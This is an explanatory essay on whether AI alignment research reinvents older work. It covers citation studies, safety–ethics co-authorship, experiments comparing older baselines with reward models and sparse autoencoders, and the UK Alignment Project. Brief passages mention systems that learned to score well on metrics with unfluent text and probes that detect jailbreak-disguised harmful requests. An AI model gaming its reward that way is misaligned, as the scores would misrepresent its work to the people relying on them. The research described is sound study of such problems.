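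People also disagree about whether outsiders are likely to find something new. In 2021 an alignment researcher proposed finite factored sets, an alternative to the standard mathematical treatment of causality. A commenter on Casper's post complained that the posts about them ignored causal representation learning, an academic field that also studies how to find causal variables when nobody has defined them in advance. Another reader asked which page of the older work already contained the theory. The commenter replied that finite factored sets were a distinct approach, but that people who don't know what hundreds of others have tried are unlikely to improve on it. This is a sensible expectation about research in general, but it doesn't show that any particular idea is old.

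The newcomers also made interpretability popular, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who note that charities associated with effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants. Many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for that label. The older community therefore gained from the boom, although Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that some of the money may disappear if alignment researchers lose interest. They also think the shared label hides a division that still leads to duplicated research. Some duplication is acceptable in a field that grows quickly.

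### Closer contact since 2023

By 2024 the NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities were already mixing. Longtime NLP researchers spoke at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and the ACL had relaxed a preprint policy that had deterred some outsiders. Mechanistic interpretability researchers were submitting more papers to general machine-learning conferences, though not yet to the specialised NLP venues that covered the same subject.

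By 2025, some of the people involved were working together. Casper and Geiger both co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' survey of open problems, published in a journal that September, along with Nanda and several NLP researchers. In *Causal Abstraction*, a journal article published that May, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) presented their theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and used it as a common language for activation patching, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and other methods. Two years earlier, their work was cited in the discussion of Casper's post as something the AI safety community was failing to engage with.

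Researchers' disagreements are increasingly about methods. Christopher Potts, one of Geiger's co-authors, wrote *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap parody about an imaginary feud between researchers who favour sparse autoencoders and those who favour causal interventions.

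## What citation counts show about how far back and how widely researchers read

The complaints about reinvention concern particular papers, so they can't show how common the problem is. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, can cover many thousands of papers. It shows that AI researchers increasingly cite recent work and mostly cite their own specialty, but it provides much less evidence about whether they are missing anything useful.

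### How the measures work

The age of a citation is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited work. If a paper from 2020 cites works from 2018, 2016 and 1952, the ages are 2, 4 and 68. Their mean is about 25 years and their median is 4. Because one old work can raise the mean so much, researchers often also report the median or the share of citations that are at least ten years old, which is a third in this example. To compare years, they average these figures over all the papers published in each year.

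Researchers usually measure citations between fields by dividing the observed number by the number expected if authors ignored field boundaries. If 40% of papers are about language, and 80% of the citations in those papers go to other language papers, the ratio is 2.

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) defines "citational amnesia" as a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. The paper says nobody can measure this directly, because experts have to judge what counts as "enough", "relevant" and "good". A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work, as the case of causal scrubbing showed. Papers can also cite work they draw little from, as the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences did with the literature on preference elicitation.

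Researchers can also get old ideas from recent papers. Ziegler and colleagues credited their 2019 method to Christiano's 2017 paper, but the formula behind the method dated from 1952 or earlier. Citation counts also can't show whether an uncited paper would have helped.

### Younger reference lists

Singh and colleagues studied 71,568 papers in the main archive of NLP research. About 62% of the works they cited came from the preceding five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. Cited works were most often one year old, and beyond that age, citations halved with roughly every four additional years.

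From 1990 to 2014, NLP papers increasingly cited older work, apart from a dip around 2000. In 2014, Alex Verstak and colleagues reported a similar rise in most of the fields they examined and attributed it to online search and digital archives. But in NLP, the share of citations to work at least ten years old fell from about 30% in 2014 to 17.5% in 2021.

The number of old references fell less sharply than their share, because reference lists grew by 42% over the same years. If a typical paper had 20 references in 2014, about six were old. By 2021 it had about 28, of which five were old. Authors mostly added recent papers rather than dropping old ones.

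*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compares NLP with other fields, using about 300,000 papers from a preprint server.

| Field | Mean citation age, 2013 | Mean citation age, 2022 | Growth in papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 10.9 | 6.2 | 33-fold |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 | 22-fold |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 | 20-fold |
| General AI | 17.6 | 7.2 | 1.5-fold |
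| Security and cryptography | 9.7 | 7.6 | 6-fold |
| Statistical methods | 13.3 | 14.7 | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 | 1.8-fold |
| Information theory | 9.7 | 10.0 | 1.3-fold |

The average for the four AI fields fell from 12.2 years to 6.7. The first figure is probably too high, because the figure for general AI dropped from 17.6 to 12.2 within a year, possibly because a conference on uncertainty in AI uploaded decades of its old papers to the server in 2013. Without general AI, the average still fell a lot, from about 10.5 years to 6.6.

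In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) sampled a database of about 240 million papers, covering 20 broad fields from 1980 to 2023. NLP had the youngest citations of any field they list, with a mean age of 9.4 years, just below medicine and machine learning. History had the oldest, at 14.9 years. Citations of older work had fallen from their peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning. Unlike Nguyen and Eger, they also found recent declines in mathematics, linguistics, psychology and other fields.

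The percentages in these studies are hard to compare. For NLP in 2021, Nguyen and Eger put the share of old citations below 4%, while Singh and colleagues put it at 17.5%. Both relied on the same search engine for reference lists, which Nguyen and Eger found makes more errors with older publications. All three studies agree on the direction of the trend in AI, which is better evidence than any single percentage.

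### Growth or forgetting

Nguyen and Eger attribute the trend to the field's growth. Submissions to the main NLP conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so they argue that 2022 contained about five years' worth of papers by 2013 standards.

If a field's output grows by a fraction g every year, and researchers pick their references at random from everything the field has ever published, the number of papers available from n years ago is proportional to 1/(1 + g)^n and the mean age of a citation is 1/g years. The mean falls from 20 years at 5% growth to 10 years at 10% and 5 years at 20%, even though researchers in this example neither prefer new papers nor forget old ones.

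Suppose the field had long grown by 10% a year and then sped up for nine years. At 20% a year, about the rate for conference submissions, the mean age of references would fall from 10 years to 7.8. At 47% a year, the rate for NLP preprints, it would fall to 3.6. The actual mean for NLP fell from 10.9 years to 6.2, which is between these two results. Conference submissions may understate the growth in relevant papers, and preprint counts overstate it because researchers also became more willing to post preprints. Growth could therefore account for the whole decline, although this calculation assumes that authors choose references at random, which they don't.

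The comparison between fields mostly supports this explanation. Security grew sixfold and its citations became younger, while the age of citations in slow-growing information theory hardly changed. Statistics is an exception, since its output more than tripled but its citations became older. Perhaps statistical methods go out of date more slowly than AI systems do.

Wahle and colleagues dispute the growth explanation. They divided each field's citation age by the logarithm of its number of papers, and the decline in NLP was still 10.4%. But this adjustment depends on a field's size, whereas the mean age in the calculation above depends on its growth rate. A field that grew steadily would keep the same mean age, yet its adjusted age would fall every year. Their better argument is that citation habits differ among the many fields that are growing. They suggest that reviewers who favour recent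 papers, pressure to publish and the spread of preprints may also have contributed.

An old paper now has to compete with far more new ones for a reader's attention, so it may be neglected about as much even if readers are no more biased toward recent work than before. However, neglect isn't always permanent. Wahle and colleagues ranked NLP papers from the 1980s by their citations in the 1990s and again by those in the 2000s, and found practically no correlation (−0.04). They give the example of the LSTM, a type of neural network published in 1997, which became popular only once computers were fast enough to make it practical.

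### Citations between neighbouring fields

Wahle and colleagues found that when NLP papers cite computer science, the cited works are mostly 4 to 10 years old. When they cite other fields, the works are more typically 10 to 20 years old, with an average of about 13 years for mathematics and linguistics. Researchers who look outside computer science therefore tend to reach further back, but they may be citing the established classics of other disciplines and missing more recent findings.

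In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced citations between AI and other fields back to 1950. Early AI papers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. Their summary, *evolution of AI*, also describes a declining reliance on psychology and cognitive science, which have long studied human judgment.

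Even closely related fields within AI cite one another less than one might expect. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) linked 32,559 papers from leading conferences and journals in NLP, machine learning and computer vision, and sorted the links into six types, such as one paper addressing a limitation stated in another. From 2022 to 2024, papers in each field were linked to others in the same field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as chance would predict.

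These figures exaggerate the separation somewhat, because the method connects papers partly by the similarity of their text, and papers from the same community use similar language. When Muntakim and colleagues repeated the analysis with 138,049 real citations, the ratios were 2.0 to 2.3. Vision papers cited machine learning 1.12 times as often as chance would predict. NLP and vision papers still cited each other far less than chance would predict, with ratios of 0.06 in one direction and 0.11 in the other.

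A ratio of 2 isn't necessarily bad, since a paper on translation has more reason to cite other work on language than to cite work on recognising faces. Nobody knows what the ideal ratio is. The result is relevant to rediscovery mainly because the researchers who took mechanistic interpretability from computer vision to language models crossed the widest gap of the three.

### Who works with whom

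Researchers also pick up ideas from their co-authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) maps co-authorship in two communities that study how to prevent harm from AI. Safety researchers focus on controlling capable systems, while ethics researchers focus on fairness, accountability and present harms.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 216 keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They classified authors the same way, and analysed the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers.

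The researchers report that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same community, compared with about half if the safety and ethics communities had mixed freely. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the community labels at random. The two groups are therefore further apart than chance would explain, but not drastically so.

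The safety and ethics communities look less isolated than they would from the 83.1% figure alone, because 51% of the regular authors in the network publish on both subjects. The corresponding shares were 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors. These three figures fit together exactly if every collaboration in the calculation was between authors classed as safety or ethics, so the study must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to one side.

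Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connection between the communities depends on a few well-connected people. The top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities, compared with 86.4% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration is a feature of the whole network rather than of the divide.

*What holds AI safety together*, a project by two social science students, found a similar dependence on intermediaries within AI safety. The students mapped 200 prominent papers with 1,815 authors, over 95% of whom belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of intermediaries. Universities were more central than the big AI companies, whose researchers mostly worked with their own colleagues. The students chose the papers by hand from reading lists and other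 sources, and readers objected that several hundred papers were missing. The map may therefore exaggerate the importance of well-known authors.

Co-authorship is weaker evidence of what researchers read than citations are, because two people can read each other's work for years without writing anything together. Co-authorship still matters here because several of the successful borrowings involved someone who knew both fields, such as Gillian Hadfield with incomplete contracts or Yael Kalai with interactive proofs.

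### Whether outsiders are widening the field

The spread of language models has drawn in researchers from many disciplines. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on language models by 7,106 researchers with the most similar paper each had written in the previous five years. The average number of disciplines per paper rose from 2.5 to 3.1 among researchers from outside AI and from 2.69 to 2.86 among those already in the field.

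Some of the increase among outsiders is almost automatic, because a doctor who writes about language models will usually have computer science added to the list of disciplines. The largest group of outsiders came from medicine, and many of them were applying language models to problems in their own field. This work broadens the use of AI but doesn't necessarily bring medical ideas into AI research.

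In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) found the opposite trend within technical AI research. They used a classifier to find sentences about ethical or social concerns in 101,919 preprints. From 2014 to 2024, the share of these sentences written by teams that included social scientists or humanists (but no natural scientists) fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The share written by teams of only computer scientists rose from 49.0% to 71.2%.

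The mixed teams' smaller share could still mean more work in total, because the number of AI preprints in Nguyen and Eger's data grew more than twelvefold between 2013 and 2022. But a computer scientist who reads about a social problem in a recent paper is more likely than before to be reading another computer scientist. The disciplines that have studied such problems longest now have a smaller part in the discussion.

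### The missing study of alignment papers

Nobody appears to have published a study of how old, or how varied, the citations in alignment papers are. The closest studies measured other things:

- Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers and found a sharp increase in research from 2015.
- *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) collected the alignment literature and sorted it into subfields.
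- *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) scored the philosophical positions of 94 influential papers, starting from four well-known ones on training with human preferences.
- *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a preregistered study of at least 30 alignment papers, but reports only a pilot with ten. None of the ten cited an independent replication or an outside audit of its main claim. The study doesn't record the age of citations.

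One obstacle to citation analysis is that much alignment research appears outside journals and conferences. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the alignment researchers who answered a 2022 survey considered the Alignment Forum, a website for posts and discussion, their main place to share research. The large citation studies use databases built around papers, so they would miss much of this work. The students who mapped AI safety considered citation analysis but couldn't find a sensible way to weight citations by time in a field of posts and preprints.

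The figures for NLP and machine learning are therefore the nearest substitute. The references in alignment papers are probably also recent, because the field is growing so fast. The annual number of safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, or about 38% a year. At that rate, researchers would cite mostly recent work even if they chose fairly from everything in their field. A useful study would have to ask specialists in the older disciplines which omitted works were relevant, as well as count the ages of references.

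## Experiments that compare older methods with newer ones

When two groups of researchers rarely read each other's work, running an older method on a newer method's task can test whether either group loses anything as a result. This test is more direct than counting citations, which can show only that the groups rarely read each other. Since 2025, several teams have run such experiments for reward models and sparse autoencoders.

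### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Reward models and evaluation metrics both score text, the former to train a language model and the latter to report how good a system is. Researchers in machine translation have been building and testing metrics for decades. From about 2016, several groups used metrics as rewards, training systems to produce text that shared many words with a human reference. The systems often learned to score well with text that wasn't fluent. Metrics that compared meanings rather than words reduced this problem. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that research on reward models then developed largely apart from research on metrics and repeated some of its mistakes.

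For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers on reward models and up to 300 on metrics, with about 10,000 citations per subject per year. A citation counted as crossing between the subjects if the cited paper's title or abstract contained the other subject's keywords, such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed. Almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers were to other work on reward models, while 15–20% of those in metrics papers were to other work on metrics. The keywords are crude, since "policy" also counted as a sign of reward modelling, but the gap is large.

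To find out whether the separation matters, Gehrmann used a test in which reward models pick the better of two translations, as rated by people. Guessing would score 50%. The test's creators had written that hard items required more sophisticated mechanisms, but hadn't tried any translation metric. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, and compared its accuracy on the hard items with that of the two best language models.

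| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |

CometKiwi was the best judge of translations into Chinese and nearly the best for German, although Aya has almost 60 times as many parameters. For translations into English, it was not much better than guessing. Its average over the four directions was 68%, compared with about 72% for each of the others. The test therefore left out a useful baseline that takes little compute, but not a better judge overall.

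The other experiment tested how well models detect whether a news article supports a summary of it. It used 7,793 examples from SEAHORSE, a 2023 collection of human judgments that Gehrmann had helped to create. A dedicated model trained on SEAHORSE data had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgments. Large language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached at most 0.50.

The dedicated model's advantage is weaker evidence than it looks. The language models matched the human label 70–74% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (73%), so some of the advantage may come from learning these raters' habits. Gehrmann acknowledges this possibility and cites another study in which language models beat dedicated ones in a similar setting.

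Gehrmann wants the two groups to share methods but not to merge. If developers trained a model on the same measure they used to report its quality, the reported figure would become unreliable (Goodhart's law).

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers long judged sparse autoencoders by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations. In early 2025, three groups instead tested whether the autoencoders helped with tasks that matter in their own right.

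*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Detection required a method to recognise passages that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The detection score was the chance that the method ranked a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Steering required the method to make the model work the concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall steering score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

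The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it. The table shows averages over two layers of each model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. A bag-of-words classifier only counts words.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
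| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Counting words worked far better for detection than choosing an autoencoder feature by its label. But when Wu and colleagues used the 144 examples to choose the feature, the autoencoder did slightly better than word counting. Most of the gap in detection therefore came from the labels, which a language model had written. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the result to the labels.

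Better selection didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder. A direction that separates two kinds of text isn't necessarily one that the model uses to produce them. Asking for the concept in a prompt, a newer method, steered far better than the other methods.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied detection in more depth in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they trained five standard classifiers, including logistic regression (which dates from the 1950s), on a model's activations and kept whichever did best on validation data. They then added probes built on autoencoder features to the candidates and checked whether the final choice did better on new data. With plenty of training data, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe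 for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to help more under difficult conditions, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be harder to mislead. But autoencoders gave no improvement on average with as few as two training examples, or when one answer was much rarer than the other. Simple logistic regression also did better when some training labels were wrong, and usually when the test data differed from the training data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a repeated pattern in which autoencoders looked promising until someone tried hard to find a strong baseline. The negative result is more convincing because the researchers had wanted autoencoders to win.

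At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests. They used 4,046 training prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. A linear probe was nearly perfect. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding relevant information.

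The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe too. After this project and similar results elsewhere, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Discussing the DeepMind results, Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes. In Marks's view, the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers that rely on a few concepts generalise better, and they might not, however good the features are. Marks thinks interpretability is more useful when nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept. In one case, researchers wanted a classifier to identify people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender. They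 removed its gender-related features by hand, without any examples labelled by gender. But simply deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

The objection is reasonable for the broad claim that autoencoders find meaningful features, but less reasonable for their practical use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that the large gap suggested the autoencoder had missed the right concept.

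### Results from 2026

Later studies have narrowed the gap in steering without reversing the main result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled autoencoder features by matching them with the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum. For several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. This supports the suspicion that poor labels had held autoencoders back. But the team tested features they had selected as good matches, which is easier than finding a feature for any concept a user might want.

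*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers answers towards six levels of thinking from educational theory, such as "understand" and "evaluate". Its sparse method scored highest on five of the six. On "understand" it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for the non-sparse version and 0.752 for a difference of means. On "evaluate" the sparse and non-sparse versions differed by only 0.01.

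In other settings the simpler method still performs much better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies. In one, researchers controlled which language a model answered in. A difference of means scored 84.5 when calculated from the original activations and 42.3 when calculated from autoencoder features, though the two versions used different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe if the property to be predicted is already known. They think an autoencoder is more worthwhile for discovering properties nobody has thought to look for, or for comparing many questions with the same set of features.

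In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) returned to classical sparse coding, the older method from which sparse autoencoders descend, which runs a separate search for each input. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2, sparse coding averaged 95.79% accuracy, compared with 94.63% for a sparse autoencoder and 95.62% for a linear probe. It made about a fifth fewer errors than the autoencoder but was only slightly more accurate than the probe.

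Their synthetic tests, in which they knew the true concepts, also showed the limits of the older method. With up to 500 concepts, it classified new combinations correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 10,000 concepts, it recovered the concepts poorly and did worse than the probe. The same search was almost perfect when the researchers supplied the true directions, so the hard part is learning them. A language model probably represents far more than 10,000 concepts, so Bricken and colleagues' choice of the more scalable autoencoder still looks defensible.

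### How the choice of baseline affects the result

A baseline's score depends on how well it was tuned. In AxBench, LoRA scored about 0.64 on the smaller model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the same benchmark and model, with the same judge and prompts. That is also above the 0.70–0.73 that Wu and colleagues reported for prompting on that model. The later experiment chose each concept's learning rate using results on the other 499 concepts, so the improvement didn't come from tuning on the test concept. Some of the original ranking therefore seems to have reflected tuning, and matching the 2025 LoRA score is less impressive than it first appeared.

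Researchers also choose to revive older methods that they know and expect to do well, and they rarely report how many others they tried. Gehrmann used a dataset he had helped to build, and Wu and colleagues included a new steering method of their own, which beat everything except prompting and fine-tuning. None of this is improper, but a handful of successful revivals can't show how often a randomly chosen old method would succeed. These experiments also can't show whether a method that nobody thought to include would be useful.

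Most of the successful baselines hadn't been neglected. Interpretability researchers were already using linear probes and differences of means. The autoencoder experiments mainly show that comparing a new method with weak alternatives can be misleading. Gehrmann's translation test comes closer to measuring what researchers lose by ignoring another literature, but it covers only one metric and four language directions.

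### Random networks as a control

The clearest case of an unheeded warning concerns how researchers evaluate autoencoder features. Researchers usually have a language model describe each feature. In one common test, another model reads passages with some words highlighted and uses the description to judge which highlights mark where the feature was active. If it judges accurately, the feature gets a high automatic interpretability score.

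In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as features from the trained models. Scores fell close to chance only in a separate control, in which the researchers kept the trained model but gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

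A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, which are very easy to describe. The autoencoders did find a difference between trained and random models that the standard score didn't measure. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the random ones they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

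Probing researchers had used this kind of control years earlier. In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman trained probes on a language network with random weights. The probes identified parts of speech strikingly well when they had enough training data. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised control tasks and found that a small neural-network probe could learn meaningless labels nearly as well as real parts of speech. In computer vision, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some saliency maps hardly changed when they randomised a network's weights. Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo's work as the model for their own check.

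Some researchers had noticed the warning. Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random networks in 2023, and their scores differed between the two. But their model had only one layer, and Heap and colleagues found that the gap shrank as models grew. An earlier study of chess-playing networks also found much better features in trained networks than in random ones. Researchers were wrong to assume that a check that had worked on a small model would also work on larger ones. Following the older practice of running a random control with every new model would probably have revealed the problem sooner.

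Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or let them change only slightly, and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge.

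The restricted versions could still learn something. In one, each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which is considerable room to adapt. A separate test with artificial data provides stronger evidence. The researchers mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, making some features much more common than others. Four popular types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. They mostly found the common features, while a safety researcher may care most about a rare one, such as an intention to deceive.

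### Computation and hand-built knowledge

A general argument also suggests that many older methods will lose. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that methods that make good use of more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if the available computing power were fixed. Adding their own expertise helps at first, but computing gets much cheaper within a few years, and simpler methods that can use the extra power overtake theirs. Sutton's examples were chess and Go, where large-scale search and learning beat hand-written strategy, and speech recognition and computer vision, where learned models replaced rules about sounds and edges.

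AxBench contains a small piece of evidence for Sutton's argument. The average steering score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the smaller version of Gemma 2 to 1.07 on the larger one, while the scores for difference of means and sparse autoencoders stayed at about 0.24 and 0.17. Adding a fixed direction apparently doesn't make use of everything the larger model has learned, as prompting does. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

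The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that people still put a lot of design into methods that seem general. Convolutional networks, for example, recognise an object anywhere in an image because their designers built that ability in. Sutton's argument is also about hand-built knowledge, not the age of a method. Search and learning are old ideas, and the Bradley–Terry formula is still used in RLHF partly because developers can attach it to a neural network of any size.

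**Formal verification** has been harder to scale. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 hidden neurons. Each neuron used a ReLU, which is either on or off, so there were up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Their program could rule out most of these without checking them individually. But they also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network.

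Later tools mostly calculate a range that each neuron's value must stay within. This is much faster, but the ranges can become too wide to be useful. For example, x − x is always zero, but if x lies between −1 and 1, a tool that treats the two terms separately can only bound the result between −2 and 2. Such errors tend to build up from layer to layer. As a result, tools that work on quite large image networks still can't handle networks nearly as large as the biggest language models.

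In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues used interpretability to shorten proofs of how accurately small transformers find the largest number in a list. A computer can check all 17 million possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, but it cannot check the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. Understanding how the transformers worked allowed much shorter proofs, but these usually guaranteed a lower accuracy than the transformers achieved.

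Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, has a similar problem. In a language with 20 operations, there are about 10¹³ programs of ten steps and 10²⁶ of twenty. Classical systems therefore worked best in narrow languages that experts designed for one purpose. One success was a 2013 feature of Microsoft Excel that fills in a column of text from a few examples. For general programming, language models trained on large amounts of code have since overtaken these systems, much as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

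Researchers have also used program synthesis to explain neural networks. In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks and automatically converted what the networks had learned into Python code. This older approach succeeded on 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve. GPT-4, working from examples of the tasks, solved 30. Nobody has done anything comparable for a whole large language model, and much of such a model's behaviour may not correspond to any short program. For the parts that do, a language model could propose candidate programs and classical tools could check them against the network.

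## Programmes that bring other disciplines into alignment

Interpretability researchers already knew about linear probes when they tested them against sparse autoencoders. A method from a discipline that nobody in alignment has studied won't be included in such a comparison unless somebody introduces it. Three organisations have deliberately tried to bring in outside ideas. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays academics to work on alignment problems, the PIBBSS fellowship recruits researchers from other sciences, and the software company AE Studio tests ideas it considers neglected. One can treat each programme as a trial of this approach, though none has a control group.

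### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's research agenda describes identifying problems by sketching the argument a developer would need to show that an AI system is safe, then looking for gaps in it. The institute expects that many of these gaps can become well-defined problems in existing disciplines, and it funds experts in those disciplines who don't yet work on alignment. Research on debate had developed in much the same way, when complexity theorists responded to the problem of hidden flaws with prover-estimator debate.

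In July 2025 UK AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to their own subject. Introducing the list, the Alignment Project said it had deliberately focused on "areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates".

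Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and is now AISI's chief scientist, explained the reasoning in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Researchers have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches, so a new angle may be more likely to transform it than to transform a mature field. Irving accepted that there is a real chance none of the bets will work, but added that evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would also be valuable. This is true, but it makes the programme difficult to evaluate, because solving a problem and failing to solve it could both count in its favour.

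The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted team had four weeks to improve its proposal with a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants.

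By then, total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages about £450,000 per project, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million. These are large sums for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year.

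Only some of the fund's 60 grants clearly support projects that import ideas from other disciplines. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a physics-inspired training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a network will learn. Stanford's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project led by the statistician John Duchi on what data AI systems need to reflect honest human preferences. Other projects come from within AI research, such as one at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the fund's advisory board.

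In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a further round that summer. By August, the project's website said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

### Incentives for AI systems

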